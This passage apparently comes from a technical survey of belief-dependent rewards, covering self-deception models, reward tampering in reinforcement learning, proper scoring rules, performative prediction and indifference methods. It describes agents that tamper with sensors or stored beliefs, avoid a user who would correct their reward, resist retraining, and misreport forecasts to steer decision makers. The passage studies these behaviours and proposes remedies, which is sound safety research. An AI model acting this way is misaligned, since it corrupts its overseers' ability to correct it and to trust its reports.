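Suppose *q* is 0.5, and her ability is 0.8 if there was no bad news and 0.4 if there was. If she always remembers bad news, remembering none means her ability is 0.8. If she forgets half of the bad news, *r* is 2/3 and remembering none supports an estimate of only 0.67. If she forgets all of it, *r* is 0.5 and her estimate is always 0.6, the same as if she had never received any news.

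Now suppose ego utility is linear and equal to her estimate. Before any news comes, she expects her estimate to average 0.6 whether or not she will forget bad news, so forgetting can't raise the average. But once bad news has come, forgetting it raises her estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, so she forgets it. As a result, she rates herself at 0.6 instead of 0.8 after good news, because remembering no bad news no longer shows that there was none. If forgetting takes any effort, she would have been better off unable to do it. Linear ego utility therefore gives her a reason to suppress bad news even though it gave her no reason to avoid hearing the news.

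Forgetting can also trap someone who uses confidence to motivate herself. Take the earlier project, but let the effort cost 0.3 one time in five and 0.45 otherwise, and suppose that she learns the cost just before deciding whether to work. Two habits can each sustain themselves:

| Habit | Her estimate when she recalls no bad news | When she works | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers all bad news | 0.8 | At either cost, unless she recalls bad news | 0.19 |
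| She forgets all bad news | 0.6 | Only when the cost is 0.3 | 0.06 |

If she normally remembers everything, recalling no bad news makes her very confident. Forgetting bad news would then lead her to work even at a cost of 0.45, when her true chance is only 0.4. The risk of overconfidence outweighs the benefit, so she keeps remembering. If she normally forgets, recalling no bad news reassures her less. Forgetting then gets her to work only when the cost is 0.3, which is what she wants, so she keeps forgetting. The second habit leaves her much worse off, because she holds back even when her ability is 0.8. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose entourage never dares to bring bad news, and who can't be sure things are going well even when they are.

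In their general model, the agent forgets if its bias toward the present is strong and remembers if the bias is weak. At intermediate levels, either habit is possible, as is a partly selective memory. A small change in the bias, or in the effort of forgetting, can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

Self-deception can leave most people overrating themselves even if everyone reasons as a Bayesian. If 70% of people receive bad news and nine in ten of them forget it, 63% of the population overrate themselves. The 30% who received no bad news underrate themselves by a larger amount, so the errors cancel on average, yet almost everyone believes they are a little better than average.

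Self-deception is much easier if people don't know about their own forgetting. Someone who treats every clear memory as proof of good news would estimate her ability at 0.8 whatever happened. People are probably somewhere in between, and Bénabou and Tirole find that the traps remain as long as people understand their own habits well enough. A program that deletes a record and then updates as though the record had never existed has no such understanding, so the formula for *r* does not limit its self-deception. In a later model, from *Fragile Self Esteem*, a person's opinion of her ability depends on which memories come to mind and how she interprets them.

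### Convenient priors

A person can also start from a belief that benefits her and update it correctly. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), propose that people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over their lives, calculated with the true probabilities. Well-being here includes both what happens to them and what they look forward to. Each person takes her beliefs as given and makes the best choices she can.

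Suppose an agent chooses a stake *a* that pays *am* − *a*²/2 on average, where *m* is the return on each unit staked. The true *m* is 0.2. An agent that believes *m* is *x* stakes *x*, since that maximises *ax* − *a*²/2, and looks forward to a payment of *x*²/2. What it actually gets is 0.2*x* − *x*²/2. If anticipation has a weight of 0.2, its total well-being is

0.2*x* − *x*²/2 + 0.2 × *x*²/2 = 0.2*x* − 0.4*x*²,

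which is highest at *x* = 0.25.

| Believed *m* | Realised value | Weighted anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (true) | 0.02000 | 0.00400 | 0.02400 |
| 0.25 | 0.01875 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 0.30 | 0.01500 | 0.00900 | 0.02400 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.01600 | 0.01600 |

The best belief is too optimistic by a quarter. The agent loses 0.00125 in realised value and gains 0.00225 in anticipation.

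A little optimism always benefits the agent here, because the gain is first-order in the error and the loss is second-order. If the belief is too high by *e*, the agent loses *e*²/2 in realised value. This loss is small for small errors because the payoff curve is flat at its peak, so a slightly wrong stake has little effect. For small errors, anticipation rises by about 0.04*e*. At an error of 0.001, the gain is about 80 times the loss. The loss grows faster than the gain, and the two are equal at an error of 0.1.

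For a given stake, the anticipation term is linear in the believed *m*, so it is harmless only while the agent's beliefs follow the evidence. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents apply Bayes' rule correctly to whatever they learn, so an agent with a convenient prior would pass a test of how it updates. A designer therefore has to check the prior as well.

The distortion depends heavily on the weight. The best belief in this example is 0.2 / (1 − weight), so a weight of 0.5 doubles it to 0.4. At a weight of 1, total well-being is 0.2*x*, which rises without limit, so the agent would adopt the highest *m* it could. Brunnermeier and Parker give both periods equal weight in their two-period examples, but their agents can't believe in impossible events, such as winning a lottery without holding a ticket.

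In their investment example, an agent may buy an asset that loses money on average if it offers a small chance of a large gain, because the agent can dream about winning. Investors who have the same reward function and face the same facts can also come to hold opposite beliefs. In one market, the true probability of a good return is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors believe it is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it.

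### Who chooses the belief?

An agent that picks 0.25 as the best wrong belief must know that the truth is 0.2, so it doesn't actually believe 0.25. Bénabou and Tirole avoid this contradiction by splitting the person into an earlier self who knows the bad news and a later self who has forgotten it. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the process that sets beliefs is hard-wired and unconscious, so people don't know their beliefs are biased and can't work back to the truth. People may start out optimistic about everything and then think harder when a mistake would be serious.

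Bénabou and Tirole doubt that evolution simply gave people a fixed optimism, because overconfidence varies between tasks, many people underrate themselves, and people often work hard to defend their self-image. This objection only partly applies to Brunnermeier and Parker's account, since in their model the bias shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. They use the same feature to argue that accurate agents need not drive optimists to extinction, and add that many economic environments favour those who take more risk. But they admit that the brain processes they describe are speculative, and their model identifies which belief would be best but doesn't explain how anyone comes to hold it.

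Someone other than the agent may choose an artificial agent's beliefs. A designer who builds many agents with different starting beliefs and keeps those with the highest total score would keep the one that believes 0.25, even if no agent ever tried to deceive itself.

Other economists have asked what utility from beliefs means if observers can see only choices. In the abstract of *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics* (2008), reproduced in the blog post *Why economics is great* (2007), Spiegler notes that nonstandard models often conflict with a narrow version of revealed preference, which equates maximising utility with making the observed choice. Models in which beliefs carry utility are one of his two test cases. For example, someone who sees an agent stake 0.25 can't tell whether it enjoys anticipation and has a convenient belief, or cares only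 about payment and has misjudged *m*.

One reply is to change the circumstances and see whether the belief changes. If the payment follows the stake immediately, the agent has no time to look forward to it, so a convenient belief should return to 0.2, while a plain mistake should stay at 0.25. Brunnermeier and Parker predict that beliefs are least accurate when errors do little harm and anticipation matters a lot. They point to experiments in which people gave more optimistic probabilities when nothing depended on their answers. This makes the theory testable, but the test requires observing more than one choice. The criticism matters less to a designer, who wrote the reward and doesn't have to infer it.

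### Corrupting sensors and stored beliefs

An agent that can alter its own equipment can raise its reward without waiting for evidence or choosing a prior. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) described a "delusion box", which an agent builds around itself so that it controls everything it observes. If its reward depends on those observations, it can give itself as much reward as it likes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats this as tampering with the input to the reward function, the program that converts information about the world into a number, and distinguishes it from tampering with the program itself.

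In one example of input tampering, an agent in a small grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a particular square, it can add a picture of a diamond to its view, as if it had taped the picture to its camera. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with pictures and then walking to the goal area, without moving any diamonds.

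If the agent steers using the same camera as the reward function, the pictures also block its own view, which gives it some reason to leave the camera alone. It no longer has that reason if the two use separate cameras.

Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed calculating the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of from the image. An agent with a good model of its surroundings knows that it taped up the pictures, so it still believes the goal area is empty and expects no reward for them. Everitt and colleagues say that this solves the problem in the grid. The camera works at first and the agent can clear it later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict future images.

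The solution works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, since a belief can't contain information that the agent never received. The reward function must also interpret the belief correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent could also exploit beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

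### The diagram test

Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow shows that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward.

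To test whether an agent has a reason to influence some item, follow the arrows forward from its decisions. If no path runs from a decision through the item to a reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. The camera lies on such a path:

action → camera → observation → reward.

The agent may therefore have a reason to tamper with the camera, but the diagram can't prove that it does. An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and under the actual formula it might not. The test can only rule incentives out, so any remaining path has to be checked by calculation.

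A further rule applies when every path from an item to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence that item is then to make it more informative. In the coin problem with ordinary payments, the onlooker's report affects the reward only by changing the agent's bet, so the agent would only ever want a better report. The exam is different:

sleep → exam result → estimate of ability → ego utility.

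When a reward depends on the agent's beliefs, what the agent learns can change its reward directly, without first changing any later choice. The agent may therefore prefer worse information.

Even an incentive to get better information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what the user wants.

### Judging the future by present beliefs

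If the agent can change the model that forms its beliefs, Hibbard's proposal needs another safeguard. Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate every possible future with its current model and reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested using the current reward function this way in 2007.

In the stake example, suppose an agent believes that *m* is 0.2 and could rewrite its stored belief to 0.25. If it calculates anticipation from the belief it would hold afterwards, rewriting raises its total from 0.024 to 0.025. If it calculates anticipation from its present belief, it foresees a stake of 0.25 that it now values at only 0.01875. Rewriting would then lower the total to 1.2 × 0.01875 = 0.0225, so the agent leaves its belief unchanged.

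The result also depends on whether the agent considers what its later self will do. Everitt and colleagues show this in another version of the grid, where the reward function mistakenly gives reward for collecting rocks and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction avoids the user, because its corrected self would stop collecting the rocks it now values. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present reward has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

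An agent that considers how training will change the model behind its belief-based reward may try to preserve its present model and resist further training. An agent that ignores this change has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Everitt and colleagues prove this for the case where the reward function stays fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the agent's beliefs, the agent may want to change those beliefs to influence them.

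The safeguard doesn't stop an agent from choosing or spoiling evidence. A student who judges every future by her present way of reasoning still prefers the sleepless night, because that reasoning correctly predicts how little she will learn from failing. The safeguard also doesn't correct a belief that is already wrong. An agent that starts out believing *m* is 0.25 will use that value to judge every future.

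Suppose an agent's reward is *p*², where *p* is the probability it assigns to being able to do a task, and the evidence supports 0.5. The agent can raise its reward from 0.25 to 1 by overwriting *p* with 1. A designer can sometimes remove this incentive by scoring the belief against the facts. The equivalent scoring rule also depends on whether the agent can do the task, and under it the same change lowers the agent's average reward from 0.25 to 0. This works only if the designer eventually learns the facts, and it may give the agent a reason to make its forecast come true.

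Another remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have had under a fixed, safe policy. Everitt and colleagues propose this for rewards that a user keeps updating, since the agent's actual behaviour can't change what would have happened under the safe policy. When the reward depends on the agent's belief, a designer could similarly use the belief that the agent would have had under that policy. That would remove the gain from avoiding a test, but also any reward for seeking out useful evidence that the safe policy would have missed.

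All these results concern what an agent has reason to do. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test them.

### Checking a proposed reward

1. Write the reward with separate symbols for the facts, the agent's evidence and its belief. If the belief enters only as a weight on outcomes, the reward is an ordinary one, and only the checks on sensors and programs in step 4 still apply.
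2. Hold the facts and the evidence fixed and change the belief. If the reward rises, the agent gains from any ability to forget, to adopt a convenient prior or to overwrite its beliefs. A reward for certainty fails this check even though it encourages an honest agent to look for evidence.
3. Let the belief follow Bayes' rule again, and compare the average reward with a good test, a spoiled test and no test. Repeat this from several starting beliefs, since an agent may want evidence at one and avoid it at another.
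4. List everything the agent can alter, including its sensors, its records, its updating program and the program that reads its beliefs. Draw the arrows from its actions through each item to the reward, and drop the items that lie on no such path.
5. For each remaining path, calculate the most the agent could gain by manipulating its beliefs and what it would lose on the task. In the stake example, these are 0.00225 and 0.00125 at the best belief, so the agent would do it.
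6. Decide which model and which reward function will evaluate the future, and whether the agent should take account of later changes to them. Then repeat steps 3 to 5, because fixing the evaluator leaves the choice of evidence open and may give the agent a reason to resist correction.

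## When the agent gains by making its predictions come true

If an agent's belief is scored against the facts, the agent can't gain by overwriting the belief, but it may be able to gain by changing the facts. Suppose someone earns a bonus each week for correctly predicting how often she will go to the gym. She can study her own habits, or she can predict zero visits and stay at home.

### Why scoring rules reward honesty

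A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The most obvious rule, a reward equal to the probability the forecaster reported for the actual outcome, encourages exaggeration. A forecaster that believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports *q* expects a reward of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, so the forecaster reports that rain is certain.

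The two most common proper scoring rules avoid this problem:

- The logarithmic rule gives ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not.
- The quadratic rule, or Brier score, gives −(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and −*q*² if it does not.

Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The derivative of its expected logarithmic score with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. Its expected Brier score is −(*p* − *q*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call the first term bias and the second variance. A forecaster that can't affect the event controls only the bias, which it removes by reporting *q* = *p*.

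Even an honest forecaster scores better on some events than on others:

| Chance of the event | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that every strictly proper scoring rule gives higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme. This matters only when the forecaster has some control over the events it faces.

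A bonus for the event itself causes a similar problem. The rule used earlier to test ability gives 2*q* − *q*² if the agent is able and −*q*² if it isn't, which is the Brier score plus 1 whenever the agent is able. The extra 1 doesn't change the best report. But a weather forecaster who received such a bonus for rain and could seed clouds would have a reason to make it rain.

### Choosing what is easy to predict

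Suppose the agent in the stay-or-bet problem also receives *w* times its logarithmic score for forecasting its own payment. If it stays, it knows it will get 0.6, so its score is 0. If it bets, its best forecast is even odds, which scores −0.693. Staying is worth 0.6 in total, and betting is worth 1 − 0.693*w* on average. Once *w* exceeds 0.577, the agent stays and gives up 0.4 in average payment because staying is easier to predict. With the Brier score, it stays once *w* exceeds 1.6.

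The agent forecasts honestly whichever action it takes, so checking its forecasts for accuracy would not expose the problem. The problem also gets worse when the agent has to make finer forecasts. If the bet paid one of eight equally likely amounts that still averaged 1, the expected logarithmic score would be −2.08, and a weight of just 0.2 would make the agent stay.

Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the bias. One result can't reveal how far a forecast was from the true chance, but several results can provide an estimate. If the agent forecasts a win with probability *q*, and a share *s* of *n* results are wins, the penalty is

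(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the agent reports 0.5 for a fair coin and the designer tosses it twice. The penalty is 0.25 if the results match and −0.25 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average penalty is zero. If the agent reports 0.7 instead, the average penalty is 0.04, the square of its error. An honest agent therefore expects no penalty whether it stays or bets, and the bet is worth 1 whatever the penalty's weight. The method needs at least two results for each situation it scores, so it doesn't work for events that happen only once.

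### The dark room

The same problem arises in a long-running debate about active inference, the theory that living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what the agent observed, so minimising it maximises a logarithmic score. Critics object that a creature with this goal would find a dark, silent room and never leave. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently repeated the objection and concluded that perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

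Defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes unpredictable input from input that conflicts with an agent's prior beliefs, which include an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. Most creatures do not expect to spend their lives in a dark room, so being in one surprises them even if little happens there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* adds that these models differ between species and between individuals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat, which might well expect a dark room. That paper includes preferences in expected free energy as prior expectations about what the agent will observe.

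The reply works, but it changes what the reward measures. Suppose our agent has built-in expectations that, whatever it does, give probability 0.7 to receiving 2, 0.2 to receiving 0.6 and 0.1 to receiving nothing. Staying then scores ln 0.2 = −1.61, while betting scores an average of −1.33. The agent therefore bets, although it could perfectly predict the result of staying. Each payment now has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the agent's actual forecast, so this is an ordinary reward written in logarithms.

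The built-in expectations must also stay fixed. If the agent updated them from experience, staying for a long time would make 0.6 the expected payment, and staying would no longer be surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows experience to shape some of these beliefs, so a designer who relies on this reply has to decide which expectations to keep fixed.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

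An agent can also score well by doing whatever it predicted it would do. We can replace the logarithmic term with a penalty *f* that applies when the agent wrongly predicts its own choice.

| | It stays | It bets |
|---|---|---|
| It forecast "I will stay" | 0.6 | 1 − *f* |
| It forecast "I will bet" | 0.6 − *f* | 1 |

The forecast "I will bet" is always self-fulfilling. Once *f* exceeds 0.4, so is "I will stay", because the fine for departing from the forecast is then larger than the extra payment from betting. Both plans are then personal equilibria. As with disappointment, an agent that forecasts from its own record can be stuck with the worse plan. If it has always stayed, it correctly predicts that it will stay again, and each time it gets 0.4 less than it would if it had predicted betting and bet.

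The logarithmic rule makes this trap harder to avoid. An agent that is certain it will stay would score minus infinity if it bet, so any positive weight on forecasting its own choice makes the forecast self-fulfilling. At a weight of 0.2, even an uncertain agent stays if it has given betting a probability below about 0.12. The Brier score limits the loss to 1, so the trap appears only at weights above 0.4.

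### When other people respond to the forecast

A forecast can also change an event by affecting what other people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such forecasts performative.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that forecasters can account for the effect of their own forecasts. Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), that an accurate forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

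Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower expected error, counting each forecast's effect on the outcomes. The two differ in a case of their coin example where a forecast *q* makes the true chance of heads 0.45 + 0.3*q* and the forecaster wants a low squared error.

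| | Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

The stable forecast is accurate, but a proper scoring rule here gives a higher expected score to the optimal forecast, which overstates the chance of heads by 0.075. The optimal forecast makes heads more likely and so easier to predict, which raises the expected score by more than the bias lowers it.

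Simple retraining leads to the stable forecast. If the first forecast is 0.5, the chance becomes 0.6. A forecaster that fits the new data then reports 0.6, which changes the chance to 0.63, and the forecasts settle at about 0.643. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, where *ε* measures how strongly the model affects the data, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error function, and *β* limits how quickly the function's slope can change. They also show that the stable and optimal models are close together when *ε* is small and the error function is well behaved.

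Retraining can also go on forever. Suppose an event happens if the forecast is below 0.5 and doesn't otherwise. Then no single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that randomising solves this problem, however abruptly the world responds. The method uses a learning algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight, and draws one of the algorithm's past forecasts at random. In this example, the forecasts would end up just above 0.5 half the time and just below it the other half. The event would happen half the time, and no fixed forecast would do much better on the same data. The method has to deploy many models before it finds a stable mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) greatly reduces that number.

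A stable forecast isn't necessarily useful. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a chosen set of accuracy tests whatever effect its forecasts have. He also shows that forecasts can pass all these tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose the public trusts a forecaster so much that each event happens with exactly the probability it reports. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all accurate, but only 0 and 1 leave no uncertainty about the outcome. Accuracy alone does not determine which of these the forecaster should report, and a scoring rule gives the best scores to 0 and 1.

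### How scoring rules choose among outcomes

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the forecast is *q*, the chance of a run becomes

*q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

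Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be accurate once readers have responded. An honest forecaster gets the same expected Brier score, −0.09, at 10% and at 90%, although the second forecast probably ruins the bank. An AI that simply maximises its Brier score will forecast that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6% and gives an expected score of −0.054. The best forecast at the low end, about 3%, gives −0.078. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is also high, at about 97%.

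Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of misreporting is typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case in which only one forecast would be accurate but another scores better. If the world's response to forecasts is a smooth function chosen at random, an optimal forecast that assigns no outcome a probability of 0 or 1 is almost never accurate.

They also limit the size of the error. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the coin example the limit is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is exactly the error of the optimal forecast. With two outcomes, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the penalty for the same mistake then has to vary enormously between probabilities. A human forecaster might lose millions of dollars at one probability and a few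 cents at another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The responses were linear and the forecaster knew them exactly, so this figure is only a rough guide to how large errors might be in practice.

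A training method can avoid rewarding this influence by holding the world's response fixed while it chooses the next forecast, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions and don't favor the accurate forecasts that score higher. They can still arrive by chance at an accurate forecast of a bad outcome. In the bank example, retraining that starts above 60% ends at 90%, but if the first forecast is below 60%, retraining ends at 10% and leads to a run, even though the forecaster has no incentive to cause one.

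Hudson lists ways a trained system might come to exploit its influence anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might also keep the best-scoring of many systems, and so select one whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. A system trained only on past events might behave differently once it can affect the events it forecasts.

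### Paying an agent to accept a new reward

An agent's forecast of its own future reward can also enter its reward. If a designer plans to replace an agent's reward function, the agent may resist the change, like the one that avoided its user to keep collecting rocks, or bring it forward if it expects to earn more under the new function. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, proposes a payment at the moment of the change equal to

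the agent's forecast of its reward under the old function − its forecast under the new one.

If the forecasts are 10 and 7, the agent receives 3 and then expects 7, for a total of 10, so it is indifferent between the change and no change.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that with this compensatory reward, an agent acts to maximise its old reward before the change and its new reward afterwards. The paper's example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If its reward is the sum of the rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. If its reward instead switches from the first job's to the second's between the jobs, the compensatory reward cancels whatever it would have gained from the extra wristbands, so it gives them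 only to people who look old enough.

The payment is correct only if the forecasts are. Suppose the old function would really bring 10 and the new one 7, but the agent misjudges the new one:

| Forecast for the new function | Payment at the change | Total after the change | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | −2 |

If the agent underestimates the new reward by 2, or overestimates the old reward by 2, it gains 2 from the change. An agent that plans with the mistaken forecast does not see this gain, because it expects 5 + 5 = 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If it does not, they advise designers to use the agent's own model for every calculation, which keeps the agent indifferent when it plans. But an agent that learns from the rewards it receives could discover, after several changes,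 that each brought more than it had forecast, and start to seek changes. An agent that can influence its recorded forecast could more simply lower the forecast for the new function, since each unit it takes off adds one unit to the compensatory reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also admit that the arrangement is unstable, because an agent could delete the correction without changing its expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new function. If the designer subtracts 99% of the 7, the added reward is 3.07. The agent then gains 0.07 from the change, so it has a small reason to seek it.

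### Scoring only forecasts that nobody acts on

A designer can randomly choose some forecasts to keep sealed, and score only those. Oesterheld and colleagues report that most earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions took a similar approach, having the system predict worlds it could not influence. This works because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke prove, an agent that receives a constant reward whenever some event happens, and can't affect the chance of that event, acts as though the event were impossible. Here the event is someone reading the forecast, so the forecaster acts as though nobody will and has no reason to steer its readers.

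The forecast therefore gives the probability of an event if nobody reads the forecast, which may not be the probability its readers want. Suppose the coin in the earlier example lands heads with probability 0.6 when nobody reads a forecast. The forecaster reports 0.6, but if people read the report, the probability becomes 0.63. This error is small because the forecast has little influence. A more influential forecast can have a large but harmless error. For example, a sealed forecast might predict a surge of infections that never comes because officials read the forecast and act on it.

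Sealing a forecast does not help when an agent forecasts its own choice, since the agent always knows what it forecast. Forecasters who can't keep their predictions secret sometimes choose events that will happen too soon for anyone to affect. Boeken and colleagues cite COVID-19 forecasters who predicted only short periods ahead, in which new public health measures would have little effect.

### Forecasting under a default policy

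Another remedy is to have the agent forecast what would happen under a fixed policy that it may not follow. If it must always forecast what the bet would pay, its expected logarithmic score is −0.693 whether it stays or bets, so the score no longer affects its choice and it bets. Someone must toss the coin even when the agent stays, because the designer needs the result to score the forecast.

In many problems, nobody can observe what would have happened under the default policy, so the designer has to estimate it with a causal model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) studies forecasts of what would happen if nobody used the forecasting system. In one setting, retraining the system on data affected by its own use does not change these forecasts, but they do not have the lowest error for the outcomes that occur when people use the system.

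Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to the concert robot. They reward it for serving a drink if the customer would have had a wristband under a default policy of always checking identification. Handing out wristbands doesn't affect what would have happened under that policy, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The default policy serves this purpose even if following it would be a bad way to act. Here, always checking would earn the robot an average reward of −1.

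### Separating the forecaster from the actor

If one agent forecasts and another acts, the actor's reward need not include an accuracy score. In the coin problem, the actor bets because betting yields more reward. But the forecaster can still influence the actor through its advice.

Boeken et al. and Hudson both adapt an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker relies on a forecaster to choose the action more likely to succeed. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. If the forecaster is honest about both, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time but is honest about B, the decision maker chooses B, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.19. Nobody tests the lie about A because A is not chosen. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%.

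Conditional forecasts, one for each action, solve part of the problem. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, the chance of success given each action no longer depends on the forecast, so an accurate answer always exists. But Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the decision maker may respond to forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee that the forecaster reports it. There are several ways around this result:

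- The decision maker can choose every action with some probability and multiply the score by 1 divided by that probability, as Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. This makes every forecast matter, but it means sometimes taking actions that look terrible.
- The forecaster can receive the decision maker's own utility, plus an accuracy score too small to outweigh the difference between any two actions. This requires the designer to write down that utility and to know the smallest difference.
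- The decision maker can audit forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that removes the reason to manipulate in a model with audits.

Hudson solves this by using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. Choosing an event that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Suppose two forecasters both claim that A succeeds 20% of the time, and the decision maker acts on the more favourable forecast for each action. It chooses B, and each forecaster gets zero. If one of them instead reports the true 50% for A, the decision maker switches to A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25 and the other's is −0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the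 decision maker takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, forecasters may have different evidence, or they may all make the same mistake, which competition can't expose. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, zero-sum training improved both accuracy and the decision maker's results, and it could remove manipulation that a system had already learned.

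## Psychological game theory for several agents

Psychological games describe situations in which an agent cares what others believe. For example, if a taxi passenger feels guilty about disappointing her driver, how she feels about a tip depends on what he expected. Hudson's competing forecasters affect each other's scores, but none of them cares what the others believe.

### When utility depends on another player's beliefs

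A game form specifies who can act, what each player sees, and what money or other material payoff each player gets at each possible ending. In an ordinary game, each player also has a fixed utility for every ending, whereas in a psychological game that utility can change with the players' beliefs.

The standard solution to an ordinary game is a Nash equilibrium. Each player has a strategy, which gives the probability of each action, and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, define the psychological version as a set of strategies and a set of beliefs that meet two conditions:

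- Every belief is correct. Each player is certain of the others' strategies, certain that the others are certain too, and so on.
- With all beliefs held fixed, no player can get a higher expected utility from a different strategy.

As in a personal equilibrium, a player who considers departing from a strategy doesn't expect this to change what anyone already believes.

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced the theory with an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote. A woman is sending a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she wants to surprise him. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to flowers, and let her utility be 1 − *q* if she sends flowers and *q* if she sends chocolates. In equilibrium, his belief must be correct. If she is certain to send flowers, then *q* = 1, so flowers give her 0 and chocolates give her 1, and she would rather send chocolates. Likewise,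 if she is certain to send chocolates, she would rather send flowers. The only equilibrium is for her to send each with probability one half.

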